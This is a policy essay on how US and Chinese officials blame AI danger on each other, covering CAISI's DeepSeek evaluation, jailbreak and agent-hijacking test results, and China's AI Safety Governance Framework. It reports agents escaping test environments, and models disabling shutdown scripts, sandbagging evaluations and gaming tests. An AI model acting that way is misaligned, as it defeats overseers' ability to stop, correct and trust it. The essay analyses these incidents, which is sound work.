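# How the United States and China Blame AI Danger on Each Other's Recklessness

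## Who speaks for each side and what they mean by unsafe AI

Officials in the United States and China both say publicly that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is dangerous, but they disagree about whose AI is the problem. In September 2025, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced test results for models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". His statement appears in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, a press release from his department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A year later, China's state news agency, Xinhua, published the opinion piece *Why U.S. AI giants need to hit the brakes first* (2026), which compared AI development to a motor race and called America the "reckless front-runner".

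Both statements are attributions of recklessness, meaning that they blame an AI danger on the carelessness, greed or bad intent of the rival's developers or government rather than on the technology itself. Such an attribution can be true, but checking it requires knowing what the speaker means by "dangerous", and judging its political weight requires knowing whether the speaker can commit a government to anything.

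Loss of control does not fit the rivalry well, because it threatens both countries. It means that AI systems act against their operators' intentions and people cannot reliably correct or stop them. Suppose a company in California or Hangzhou is testing an agent, a model that can use tools and take actions by itself, and the agent gets out of its test environment and starts breaking into other computers. It will spread to vulnerable machines wherever they are, and both countries have plenty of them. Beijing might benefit from a secret flaw planted in a Chinese model to harm the United States, but it has no use for an agent that nobody can stop, whoever built it.

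That gives the two governments a common interest, though not necessarily an equally strong one. A government that thinks the risk is small and the benefit of leading is large may still prefer to race and leave caution to its rival. The White House's policy site, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, opens by saying that America is in a race and intends to win it.

### Four meanings of "unsafe"

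A common complaint is that a model's safeguards fail against misuse. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that developers use to stop a model from helping with harmful requests or acting beyond its instructions. In jailbreaking, a user gets past them just by rewording a request, perhaps as a scene in a novel, until the model gives help that its developers trained it to refuse. In agent hijacking, an attacker targets the user by planting instructions in an email or web page. The agent reads them while working on the user's task and starts following them instead of the user's instructions.

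No developer has solved hijacking. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people in a contest made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 of the most advanced models. They succeeded at least once against every model, but far more often against some than others. Success rates measured under the same conditions are therefore a much better way to judge a developer's care than a single successful attack, which reveals very little.

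Safeguards also depend on how a company releases its model. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that determine its behaviour. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can filter requests and cut off an abusive user, but it can do neither once people run their own copies. In 2026, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI found that the model might be more robust against jailbreaking and hijacking than other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated, but warned that people who host such a model themselves can circumvent even robust safeguards. Accusing a developer of careless safety work is therefore different from criticising it for publishing the weights, and the second charge applies equally to OpenAI, which released gpt-oss with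 open weights.

A speaker may instead mean dangerous capability, which is how much harm a model could help someone do if it had no safeguards. The usual worries are cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. By this measure, stronger models are more dangerous, so anyone who calls Chinese models both far behind and dangerous must mean something else by "dangerous."

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which can give one developer some of the capability of another's model. Americans can object to it as copying. An executive order in the Federal Register (2026) made it US policy to protect intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries", which is broad enough to cover distillation. A separate safety objection is that the copy may gain the original's capability without its safeguards. Evidence of copying does not show whether the safeguards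 were lost.

A charge of hidden state influence can mean that a model slants its answers towards a government's line, or that it contains a backdoor, a concealed behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. Testers can count slanted answers fairly easily. It is much harder to show that somebody intended them as a weapon against foreign users, since domestic censorship could produce the same answers.

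Loss of control differs from all of these because it can cause harm without a malicious user or a scheming government. The closest official American definition is in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance that NIST's testing centre wrote with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's rules, controls or security measures. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action, so the definition excludes hijacking. A control incident can also fall well short of loss of control, for example if staff notice the agent's behaviour and shut it down within minutes.

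Speakers often switch between different meanings of unsafe AI. The Xinhua commentator begins with two problems of control: Google's Gemini hacked into other companies during a security test, and an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The next example, hackers using Anthropic's Claude against OpenAI's defences, is misuse, because the model was working as its operators intended. The commentator then turns to an error, a false intelligence report produced with AI's help that almost led the US military to board a Chinese ship. The commentator's remedy for all of these is for American companies to slow down, but that would do little to prevent an officer from trusting a false report.

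Lutnick took only three sentences to go from describing DeepSeek as "trailing far behind" to warning about the danger of foreign AI, treating weak performance as if it were weak safety.

### The testing centre and the switch to "SI"

Much of the American evidence about Chinese models comes from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It was called the US AI Safety Institute until Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the new name on 3 June 2025. The trade outlet MeriTalk noted that the new name dropped the word "safety". Lutnick said that censorship and regulation had operated "under the guise of national security" and that the centre would still keep commercial AI secure. Carvao (2025), in a Harvard Kennedy School opinion piece, read the change as a move from safety to "secure innovation" and found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory.

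In 2026 the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It reports directly to NIST's director, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, and has seventeen assignments under the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's 2025 strategy. Leading companies voluntarily work with it to evaluate their most capable models before release.

The centre's mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, has six parts:

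- develop security guidelines and help industry write voluntary standards;
- make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for national-security risks, above all in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons;
- assess the capabilities of American and "adversary" systems, the adoption of foreign ones and the state of international competition;
- look for security vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence", including backdoors, in adversaries' systems;
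- coordinate evaluations with other departments and the intelligence agencies;
- represent US interests abroad, resist burdensome foreign regulation and help to secure American dominance of international standards.

The centre thus both tests AI systems and acts as an advocate. Its duty to search for malign influence covers only adversaries' systems. This affects which measurements the centre makes and publishes, but it does not make a measured jailbreaking rate wrong. None of the six duties mentions loss of control by name, although the centre helped to write the guidance on control incidents.

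The term "Super Intelligence" comes from *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), an executive order that President Donald Trump signed on 29 September 2026. It directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents, but exempts existing rules, contracts and grants. It also gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a definition for Congress. Trump had raised the idea at the United Nations a week earlier, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. The State Department extended the change to emails, speeches and official titles while preserving legal language, according to DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026), in *State Department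 orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*.

Trump's order gives "SI", or superintelligence, the meaning that US law already gave "AI", while AI companies generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes both the order and the statute to show that the definitions match. The statute covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set, which probably includes spam filters. So when CAISSI's staff write about "adversary SI systems", they mean AI models, including Chinese ones, and are not claiming that those models exceed human ability.

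Outside government, "super intelligence" can have yet another meaning. In *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, Hammond, who works at the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, reserved the term for persistent, goal-directed agents that exceed human experts in several respects. Federal usage is also inconsistent. Giella found "AI" and "SI" side by side on State Department and Energy Department pages.

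### Whose words carry weight

Among American sources, the agencies' test reports deserve the most trust on how a model behaves, because agency staff ran the model and recorded the results. The reports are weaker evidence of policy, since they show only what the government chose to measure, and a poor score does not ban or restrict anything. It also helps to separate a report from its announcement, which may include judgments that tests cannot establish, such as Lutnick's "dangerous and shortsighted" comment on the DeepSeek results.

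The president and cabinet outrank the testers on policy, but the weight of their statements depends on the form. A signed order binds federal agencies, as the renaming did. An announcement counts for less until officials act on it. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reports that Trump announced the body in October 2026 after meeting AI company leaders. The force, which is under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, has since issued guidance. When Trump said in December 2026 that the technology "might be too super" and called for a little care, he showed that the worry had reached him, but his remark didn't commit any agency to act.

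Congressional reports come next. A committee can gather evidence and press for a law, but it cannot direct the executive branch. Its report represents the views of the members who endorse it, and they often want a particular bill passed. Members of Congress also don't accept the president's vocabulary. For example, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promised that from 2027 Congress would reserve the term "SI" for models at or near superhuman ability.

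Company executives know their own systems better than any outsider, but they also compete with the Chinese developers they warn about, and some are close to the White House. Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reported that technology executives signed a separate accord on the day of the order. According to Stanciuc, the pages Trump posted carried six of their signatures, including those of Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Their statements are good evidence of what the companies want, but not of what the government will do.

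Think tanks have the least authority because their proposals are not government policy, though officials do borrow their ideas. The Center for a New American Security states in CNAS (2025) that it does not lobby or advocate for any outside interest and that it names its donors every year, which helps readers judge its independence.

On the Chinese side, speeches by Xi Jinping and other top leaders carry the most weight, because the Communist Party directs the state and ministries follow its leadership. These speeches tend to be general, naming safe AI as a priority without specifying which tests developers should run. Ministry spokespeople give the government's position on a dispute at a given moment. The Foreign Ministry issues most of the replies to American accusations, but it does not regulate AI, so its replies are a poor guide to the rules Chinese companies face at home.

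The outlets of the party press, which are run by the Communist Party or the state, differ in authority and audience. *Qiushi* is the Party's journal of doctrine and *People's Daily* is the newspaper of its Central Committee, so a major article in either can signal official thinking. *Global Times* is a nationalist tabloid, and *China Daily* is aimed largely at foreigners. Xinhua carries both official announcements and commentary. Its "reckless front-runner" piece is commentary, labeled "Opinion", with no named author and written for an English-speaking audience. The piece is evidence that the authorities are content to put its argument before foreign readers, but not that any ministry has adopted it. The commentator relied on American news reports for two of the incidents in the piece. Its nearest American equivalent would be a newspaper editorial with official backing, which would carry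 much less weight than a statement by a cabinet secretary.

University analysts in China can be more specific than officials and sometimes more candid, and some also advise the government. But they work within limits on public dissent, and when the party press quotes them, its editors choose which views to print. Their writing can help show which arguments are permitted in Beijing, but not which ones the leadership accepts. The absence of open disagreement is also not evidence that everyone agrees.

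## The US government's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek

The report that Lutnick announced on 30 September 2025 is that year's main official evidence that a Chinese developer releases models with weak safeguards. It was the first time a US agency had comprehensively compared DeepSeek with leading American models, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). CAISI produced the report because Trump's AI Action Plan instructs the centre to study China's most advanced models and publish the results.

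In an August 2025 letter, members of the U.S. Senate (2025) asked Lutnick to look for backdoors in Chinese open models such as DeepSeek's R1, and for signs that DeepSeek was passing American data to servers in China or to the Chinese military. CAISI's published evaluation instead dealt mostly with how well DeepSeek's models work, what they cost, how easily attackers can misuse them and how often they repeat Communist Party claims, none of which can show where DeepSeek sends its users' data.

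### The models and how CAISI ran them

CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1, the model that made the company famous in January 2025, along with an update, R1-0528, and the later V3.1. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. The 19 benchmarks, or fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules, included public ones and private ones that CAISI had built with universities and other federal agencies. DeepSeek released an experimental V3.2 in the same week as the 69-page report, too late to be included, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek*.

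CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from their downloadable weights, so its results describe the models and not DeepSeek's app or online service. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, wrote that the American models also ran from local weights. That can only be true of gpt-oss, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the weights of the other American models CAISI tested.

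The American models used for comparison also change from one headline figure to the next. The hijacking figure uses GPT-5 and Opus 4, and the cost figure uses only GPT-5-mini. For jailbreaking and party narratives, NIST refers more loosely to "U.S. reference models".

### Hijacking

CAISI measured hijacking with AgentDojo, a public testing framework from researchers at ETH Zurich. According to NIST's account of its earlier work with the framework, AgentDojo simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a Slack messaging account and a bank, and gives the agent tools for each. An attack succeeds if the agent follows the planted instructions.

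Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow the malicious instructions as agents running on the American frontier models. In the simulation, some of the DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails, ran malware or gave away the user's login details.

The differences behind this ratio were also large in absolute terms. Ticong reports that R1 tried to send out users' two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for American models. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that V3.1 produced phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts, while the leading American model produced none. These results gave anyone choosing a model to read their email in late 2025 a good reason to avoid DeepSeek's.

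The gap was less clearly between China and America. CAISI found that the open-weight gpt-oss "matched or exceeded" the robustness of every DeepSeek model, a much weaker result than a twelvefold advantage. Some of the difference may therefore be between the best closed models and open-weight models generally. American models also differ a lot from one another. In the later hijacking contest with 13 models, attackers succeeded 17 times as often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5% of attempts) as against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%).

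Standard attacks may also make the strongest models look more secure than they are. Developers can train a model to resist publicly known attacks, but real attackers can invent new ones, which is why NIST argues that hijacking tests must keep changing. GPT-5 and Opus 4 might have done worse against attacks designed for them, though DeepSeek's models would still have failed against the easier standard ones.

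### Jailbreaking

For the jailbreaking test, CAISI used a well-known jailbreaking technique with openly malicious requests in areas including harmful biology, hacking and cybercrime. R1-0528 responded to 94% of the requests, while the American reference models responded to 8%.

Ticong gives somewhat different figures, 95 to 100% for DeepSeek and 5 to 12% for the American models. These are probably ranges across models or types of request, with 8% as an American average. The gap is large in both sets of figures. It also doesn't depend on comparing an open model with closed ones, because CAISI found that DeepSeek's models helped with most of the malicious requests, while the frontier American models and gpt-oss, an open American model, did not.

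The networking company Cisco had already found R1 vulnerable to jailbreaking in early 2025. Every attack in its test succeeded against R1, compared with 26% against OpenAI's o1, according to SecurityWeek. Success rates against the other models ranged from 36% to 96%, so at least one competitor did almost as badly as R1. Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's low-cost training methods might have damaged the model's safety mechanisms.

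The 94% figure measures how willing DeepSeek was to comply, and is weak evidence of how much harm its answers could do. A model can agree to help with a cyberattack and then write code that does not work. Estimating the danger would require combining the compliance rate with a measure of capability, and DeepSeek was well behind the American models on CAISI's own cybersecurity tests. The test of compliance also used a single common jailbreaking technique, so it would be wrong to conclude that a determined attacker would fail 92% of the time against an American model.

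### What a downloaded model can show

DeepSeek's weights come with only the safeguards trained into the model. CAISI's results are therefore fair evidence about the product DeepSeek chose to release, even if the company's own app blocks more harmful requests.

These results are weaker evidence about the company. DeepSeek may have tested its models for misuse and decided that the risk was acceptable, or it may have barely looked. It may also have lacked the money for more safety training. The compliance rate would look the same in all of these cases, so it cannot show that DeepSeek was careless, as a charge of recklessness implies. DeepSeek's later record counts against it more. The 2026 test *Security Stress Test* found that a jailbreak already public for the V4 Pro model's predecessor worked on V4 Pro without modification.

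Comparisons with closed models are also harder to interpret because a refusal may come from the model or from a filter on the company's server. NIST notes that when CAISI later tested the Chinese model Kimi K3, it ran closed American models with their system-level safeguards disabled, which makes the models themselves easier to compare. In the 2025 report, gpt-oss is the best control because people can run their own copies, which OpenAI cannot filter.

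How much the missing safeguards matter depends on who is trying to get past them. A criminal who downloads R1 can retrain it to stop refusing, so better resistance to jailbreaking would have been only a modest obstacle. That resistance would help more when a business offers the model to customers, who can type requests but cannot change the weights. In a hijacking, the attacker does not control the model, and the person who does wants the safeguards to work, so weakness against hijacking is a serious defect even in a model that anyone can modify.

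Whoever runs the model can add safeguards as well as remove them. Ticong reports that Huawei and Zhejiang University made a version called DeepSeek-R1-Safe, which Huawei says blocks nearly all common threats. If that is right, it suggests that DeepSeek could have released a safer R1, though we can't tell from this what the work would have cost or whether it would have made the model less useful.

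### Party narratives

CAISI built its own test of political slant because no standard one existed. It asked the models 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, in English and Chinese, according to Daily Security Review. Testers then compared the answers with Communist Party talking points. The score is the average percentage of those talking points that a model's answers align with, according to a later NIST evaluation that used an expanded set of questions.

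NIST's headline finding was that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. Ticong reports that V3.1 did so at a rate of 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, against 2 to 3% for the American models. For V3.1 at least, "four times" fits the Chinese answers, but the English rate is closer to double the American one. An American company using V3.1 in English would see a real but fairly small difference.

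Because the US government ran the weights locally, DeepSeek's servers could not have been censoring the answers. The slant must be in the model itself, and it is reasonable to tell customers that it remains when an American company hosts a copy.

The slant could still be a by-product of domestic censorship rather than an operation against foreigners. The larger slant in Chinese fits this explanation but does not prove it. CAISI also did not run a matching test of whether American models repeat Washington's claims, so the results show how far each model leans towards Beijing but not which is more politically neutral overall.

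### Safety, price and popularity in one verdict

Lutnick called the report a "groundbreaking evaluation of American vs. adversary AI". According to Tom's Hardware, he added in a post on X that letting adversaries control AI poses serious risks to American security. But when a copy of R1 runs on an American company's computers, DeepSeek cannot read the requests, change the model or switch it off. It can do these things on its own app and online service, which CAISI's tests of downloaded weights did not cover.

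According to the official summary, DeepSeek lags in "performance, cost, security and adoption". Only security concerns safety, but a reader could easily take all four findings as evidence that DeepSeek is dangerous.

GPT-5 solved 74% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and DeepSeek's V3.1 solved 40%, according to Ticong. NIST later found three cases across 40 tasks in which GPT-5 had found the solution online. These could account for at most 7.5 percentage points of the 34-point gap, so DeepSeek was still behind. But hacking is a dangerous capability, so GPT-5's higher score means it needs good safeguards more than V3.1 does.

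CAISI compared V3.1's cost with that of only one American model, GPT-5-mini, a smaller model with similar performance. It found that GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average across 13 benchmarks. DeepSeek's list prices were low, but it lost that advantage once CAISI counted the whole cost of finishing a task, including retries and calls to outside tools. Tom's Hardware wrote that the American models in general cost about 35% less, but a test of one small model does not support that claim. In 2026, NIST reported that the newer DeepSeek V4 cost less than comparable models.

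The release describes DeepSeek's adoption as both a weakness and a reason for alarm. The two are compatible, because a product can grow quickly and still have fewer users than its rivals. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by almost 1,000% since January 2025. Ticong adds that on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, V3.1 received 97.5 million queries in four weeks, about 25% more than an American open-weight model received in its first month. If a model is unsafe, more people are exposed to the risk when it is widely used.

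### Critics, supporters and Beijing

The most detailed attack on the report was Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, which called the evaluation a political "hit piece". Hartford develops uncensored open models, so he has a stake in the argument. His best point is that CAISI reported no evidence of backdoors or spyware, despite the talk of national security. When NIST wrote of agents sending out login details, it was describing a simulation in which an attacker had tricked them. Many readers could have mistaken this for the models secretly reporting to China.

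Hartford goes too far, though, in suggesting that anyone can settle the matter by running DeepSeek's weights and watching for network traffic. That would show whether the software was sending data somewhere, but not whether it had the kind of backdoor the senators worried about, such as a model that writes insecure code when a prompt contains a certain phrase. Failing to find a backdoor also does not prove that there isn't one.

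He wrongly complains that CAISI compared DeepSeek with no other open models. Gpt-oss, one of the four models it was compared with, is open. But CAISI did leave out Meta's Llama and the models from the French company Mistral. With only one American open-weight model in the comparison, it is hard to know whether DeepSeek was unusually weak for an open model or gpt-oss was unusually strong. Hartford says that gpt-oss is "hilariously easy to jailbreak" but gives no measurements to compare with CAISI's.

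Hartford's objection to private benchmarks has some merit, since outsiders cannot repeat those tests. It matters least for hijacking, where the framework is public, and more for the political questions, because CAISI chose both the questions and the talking points. Hartford accepts that DeepSeek's models are easier to jailbreak, which he attributes to lower spending on safety training. Cisco's explanation is similar. This does little to excuse DeepSeek, since critics accuse it of exactly that: spending too little on safety before releasing a powerful model.

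Supporters treated the results as confirmation of what they already believed. Divyansh Kaushik of the advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies told Axios that PRC models are easier to subvert, push party narratives and are spreading fast, and called this "Huawei on steroids", after the Chinese telecoms company. CAISI's results support each of these claims for DeepSeek, but not for PRC models in general, because every Chinese model in the report was DeepSeek's. CAISI later tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and found that no publicly available hijacking attack worked on it.

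Representative Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, hoped the report would win votes for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. The hijacking results are a good reason for an agency not to give a DeepSeek agent access to its email. For staff who just want the chatbot app on their phones, the main question is where their data goes, and the report does not help answer it.

Jack Burnham, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, accepted the security findings but was less triumphant than Lutnick. His *New Major Study Suggests DeepSeek Still Lags Behind Top American Models* (2025) notes that DeepSeek nearly matched the American models in science and mathematics and had improved quickly despite US export controls on chips. Burnham concluded that Washington should tighten the controls. That may be sensible if the goal is to keep China behind,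 but it would not improve DeepSeek's safeguards, and a developer with fewer chips might cut back on safety training first.

Neither DeepSeek nor the Chinese government appears to have answered the report directly. The closest official statement came three months earlier, after an anonymous US official accused DeepSeek of helping China's military and intelligence services. A Defence Ministry spokesman, Zhang Xiaogang, called that accusation a "slander and smear" (Jiang, 2025, *China refutes report linking AI firm to military use*). His brief rebuttal concerned a different accusation from the report's and contains nothing that can be checked against CAISI's figures.

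### Loss of control

None of the published safety results measures loss of control. In the jailbreaking test, the model obeyed a malicious user, and in the hijacking test it obeyed an attacker. The federal guidance on control incidents excludes both cases because somebody instructed the model to do what it did. The political questions tested what the models would say and gave them no opportunity to act.

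DeepSeek's high failure rates are therefore no evidence that its models are more likely than American ones to escape their operators' control. Doing whatever one is told is a different problem from ignoring instructions. To compare the two countries' developers on loss of control, CAISI would have had to remove the attacker, give each agent a legitimate task with clear limits, and record how often it broke those limits on its own or resisted attempts to stop it.

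## The claim that China neglects AI safety

CAISI's 2025 report covered one Chinese company's models, but some Americans make a broader argument about China as a whole. They say that American restraint would be pointless because China does not take AI safety seriously and would not match it. In their view, if the United States slowed down, a less careful rival would take the lead.

Tse's *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S* (2025) quotes the bluntest version of the claim, "China doesn't care about AI safety—so why should we?", but attributes it only to American policy and tech circles. Named analysts have made narrower claims. In May 2026, around the time of Trump's visit to Beijing, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called China's willingness to make and keep robust international commitments on AI safety "low", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry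 overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*. Hart, another American analyst, said in Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) that Beijing had used AI safety talks under President Biden mainly to gather information about the United States, and had often sent Foreign Ministry officials who lacked technical expertise.

Trump treats a lead over China as a strategic goal and has dismissed calls to slow down as sabotage, according to *AI末日论吵翻美国，中国为何静悄悄？* ("AI Doom Has Americans Fighting. Why Is China So Quiet?", 2026) by Chen Yuli, who writes for the Chinese business site Huxiu. Trump's case for racing does not depend on how careful Chinese developers are.

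The strongest version of the argument holds even if Chinese leaders sincerely worry about AI. They might still refuse any limit that would slow their growth or hurt their chance to catch up, and foreigners would struggle to tell whether a Chinese laboratory was keeping a promise. McGuire nevertheless wrote that dealing with the risks would require cooperation in the long run.

### Tse's rebuttal

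Brian Tse founded and runs Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing that works on AI safety. His article appeared in TIME on 13 August 2025. An organisation there has to stay on reasonable terms with the authorities, so its praise for them deserves some scepticism, but most of Tse's evidence consists of public acts that others can check.

He argued that Chinese leaders see safety as a precondition for fast development. Xi had warned of "unprecedented" risks at a Politburo study session in April 2025, and China's national emergency plan listed AI safety alongside pandemics and cyberattacks. Regulators required safety assessments before companies launched generative AI, and had recently removed more than 3,500 AI products that broke the rules. China had also issued more national AI standards in six months than in the previous three years. The number of papers by Chinese researchers on the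 safety of the most advanced models had more than doubled in a year.

This rules out indifference to AI risk in general, but several of the items have little to do with advanced models. According to Colville in *China's AI Sweep Fizzles* (2025), the 3,500 products were mini apps. The campaign against them targeted unregistered services and tutorials for misusing AI, including apps that undress people in photographs or swap their faces. During the same campaign, Tencent appears to have removed videos explaining how to reach ChatGPT, which China blocks.

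The standards are also weaker evidence than their number suggests. *AI Safety in China #21*, published by Tse's own organisation, Concordia AI, reported that the country's first national standards on AI security dealt with current harms and not with emerging frontier risks. The research papers are more relevant, and monthly output rose by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, according to a Jewish World Review column that drew on Concordia's annual report. But researchers choose what to study, so their papers don't show what the state requires of companies.

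### Ding, Xi and Chen

Tse's best-known quotation comes from Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier and one of China's seven most senior officials, who spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2025. Ding compared safety to a car's brakes, saying that a driver who can't rely on them cannot accelerate "with confidence". He also warned that if "reckless competition among countries" continued, the world would face a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, quotes the warning.

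Ding did not name the countries he considered reckless, so his charge was milder than the later Xinhua commentary, which called America the "reckless front-runner". He used the metaphor of a driver who wants good brakes so he can go faster, and he proposed rules under the United Nations without offering to slow down first.

Xi went further when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. He called for China and other countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", and for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. The speech is the best single piece of evidence that concern about loss of control has reached China's top leader.

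However, MIRI chose its quotations to show that Beijing wants to coordinate, and news coverage has a different emphasis. *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (Ng and Chan, 2026) led with Xi's complaint that some countries "overstretch" national security, a familiar objection to American technology restrictions. Xi also promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places. Loss of control was one theme of the speech, which was also a bid for leadership.

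In an essay of 13 September 2026, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, named six principal risks from AI, including a threat to the security of the country's political regime (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). He also wrote that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure (The Straits Times, 2026, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*). Chen plainly thinks AI is dangerous, but his fear of American hacking tools could just as easily lead him to conclude that China needs its own as soon as possible.

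### The AI Safety Governance Framework

The day after Chen's essay, China published a much more specific account of how people can lose control of AI systems, in the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework. The framework comes from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, which works under the guidance of the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC).

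The first version, from September 2024, treated loss of control as a distant possibility. It did not rule out a future AI acquiring outside resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and competing with humans for control, The Straits Times reports. Version 2.0, a year later, added that a sudden leap in intelligence might precede this, and made "preventing loss of control" a governing principle. It also recommended a system for assessing AI safety. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington research institute, considered this recommendation notable but cautioned that the science of such assessments was still immature, in China and elsewhere.

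In TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), loss of control is no longer only a matter for the future. The section on model risks covers models that break rules to finish a task, take system permissions and resources without authorisation, deceive the people evaluating them, hide their real abilities or refuse instructions. A box then gives examples from industry reports:

- Some models, on receiving an instruction to shut down, changed or disabled the shutdown script and carried on with their task.
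- Some noticed that they were under evaluation and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done, in order to get a better assessment.
- Some exploited flaws in a test environment to raise their scores, broke out of isolation and intruded into real systems outside.

TC260 warns that as models become more autonomous, such behaviour could make it harder to interrupt them or to trust safety tests. It also describes agents that start with a legitimate task and launch a cyberattack on their own initiative. In the preface, it says self-improving AI systems could develop beyond people's ability to predict and control them.

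Much of this behaviour would count as a "control incident" under the American federal guidance described earlier, since neither the operator nor an attacker asked for it. On paper, then, technical officials in both countries worry about the same thing. TC260 presents the behaviour as a problem with the technology and names no company or country in the box, although the third example there resembles the incidents that Xinhua's commentator used against American firms.

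The document's list of AI safety risks includes "individual countries" that use export controls and technological monopolies to cut off supplies of chips, software and services, almost certainly a reference to the United States. Even though Chinese companies specialise in open models, the document acknowledges that users may remove or weaken the safeguards on these models and that the developer cannot repair every copy. American critics of Chinese open-weight models raise the same concerns.

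The framework also repeats, almost word for word, Xi's list of measures: laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The leadership's language therefore reaches the people who write technical guidance. But the same opening section calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority".

### What "safety" means to Chinese regulators

A sceptic could accept these quotations but object that the two countries mean different things by "safety". China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), by Alex Colville, argues this in detail. Colville was responding to Westerners who saw the two countries' views converging, including Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who had written that China "cares about the same safety risks as us".

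One example of apparent convergence was a safety pledge that 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed in December 2024. The pledge included red-teaming, in which developers ask a model difficult questions to check that its answers are safe. To find out what "safe" meant, Colville consulted standards the CAC released in March 2025, which took effect that November.

The standards require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least once a month. Developers must guard against 31 main risks. Some of these also appear in international standards, but the list begins with violations of "core socialist values", including "undermining national unity and social stability". One of the bodies involved in drafting the standards helped write sample questions that treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and Taiwan's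 democratisation as an attack on national unity.

No company can legally launch a model in China without first filing it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and meeting the agency's standards, which require political obedience.

Colville also tested three Chinese models by asking, in English, for exchange programmes that help to preserve Uyghur culture. Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek's R1-0528 named none and instead praised the Chinese government's efforts to protect ethnic cultures. Alibaba's Qwen3 recommended some programmes, along with government-sponsored ones. Zhipu's model, when asked about Taiwan, denied that any "democratization process" existed there. A handful of prompts is weak evidence by itself, but CAISI's much larger test found a similar slant in DeepSeek's models.

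Colville concluded that China's first priority is control for political ends. He added that this kind of safety is itself dangerous, because it helps authoritarian governments manipulate information and shape public opinion.

The objection refutes the claim that China's approval system proves the country's frontier models are safe. A model could pass all the political questions and still help with a cyberattack or break out of a test environment. The objection also weakens Tse's point about safety assessments before launch, since much of what they assess is political.

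Colville's article is less convincing on what Chinese companies meant by their pledge. Ten of the 17 signatories had contributed to the standards, and Colville inferred that they probably understood "safety" in the same Party-led sense. But a company can help write a censorship standard because the regulator expects it to and still worry that its agents will misbehave. The article also came out more than a year before version 3.0, whose passages on shutdown scripts and escaped models have no obvious connection to socialist values. A Party this anxious about what a chatbot says on Taiwan also has good reason to fear an agent that nobody controls.

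### Binding rules and voluntary ones

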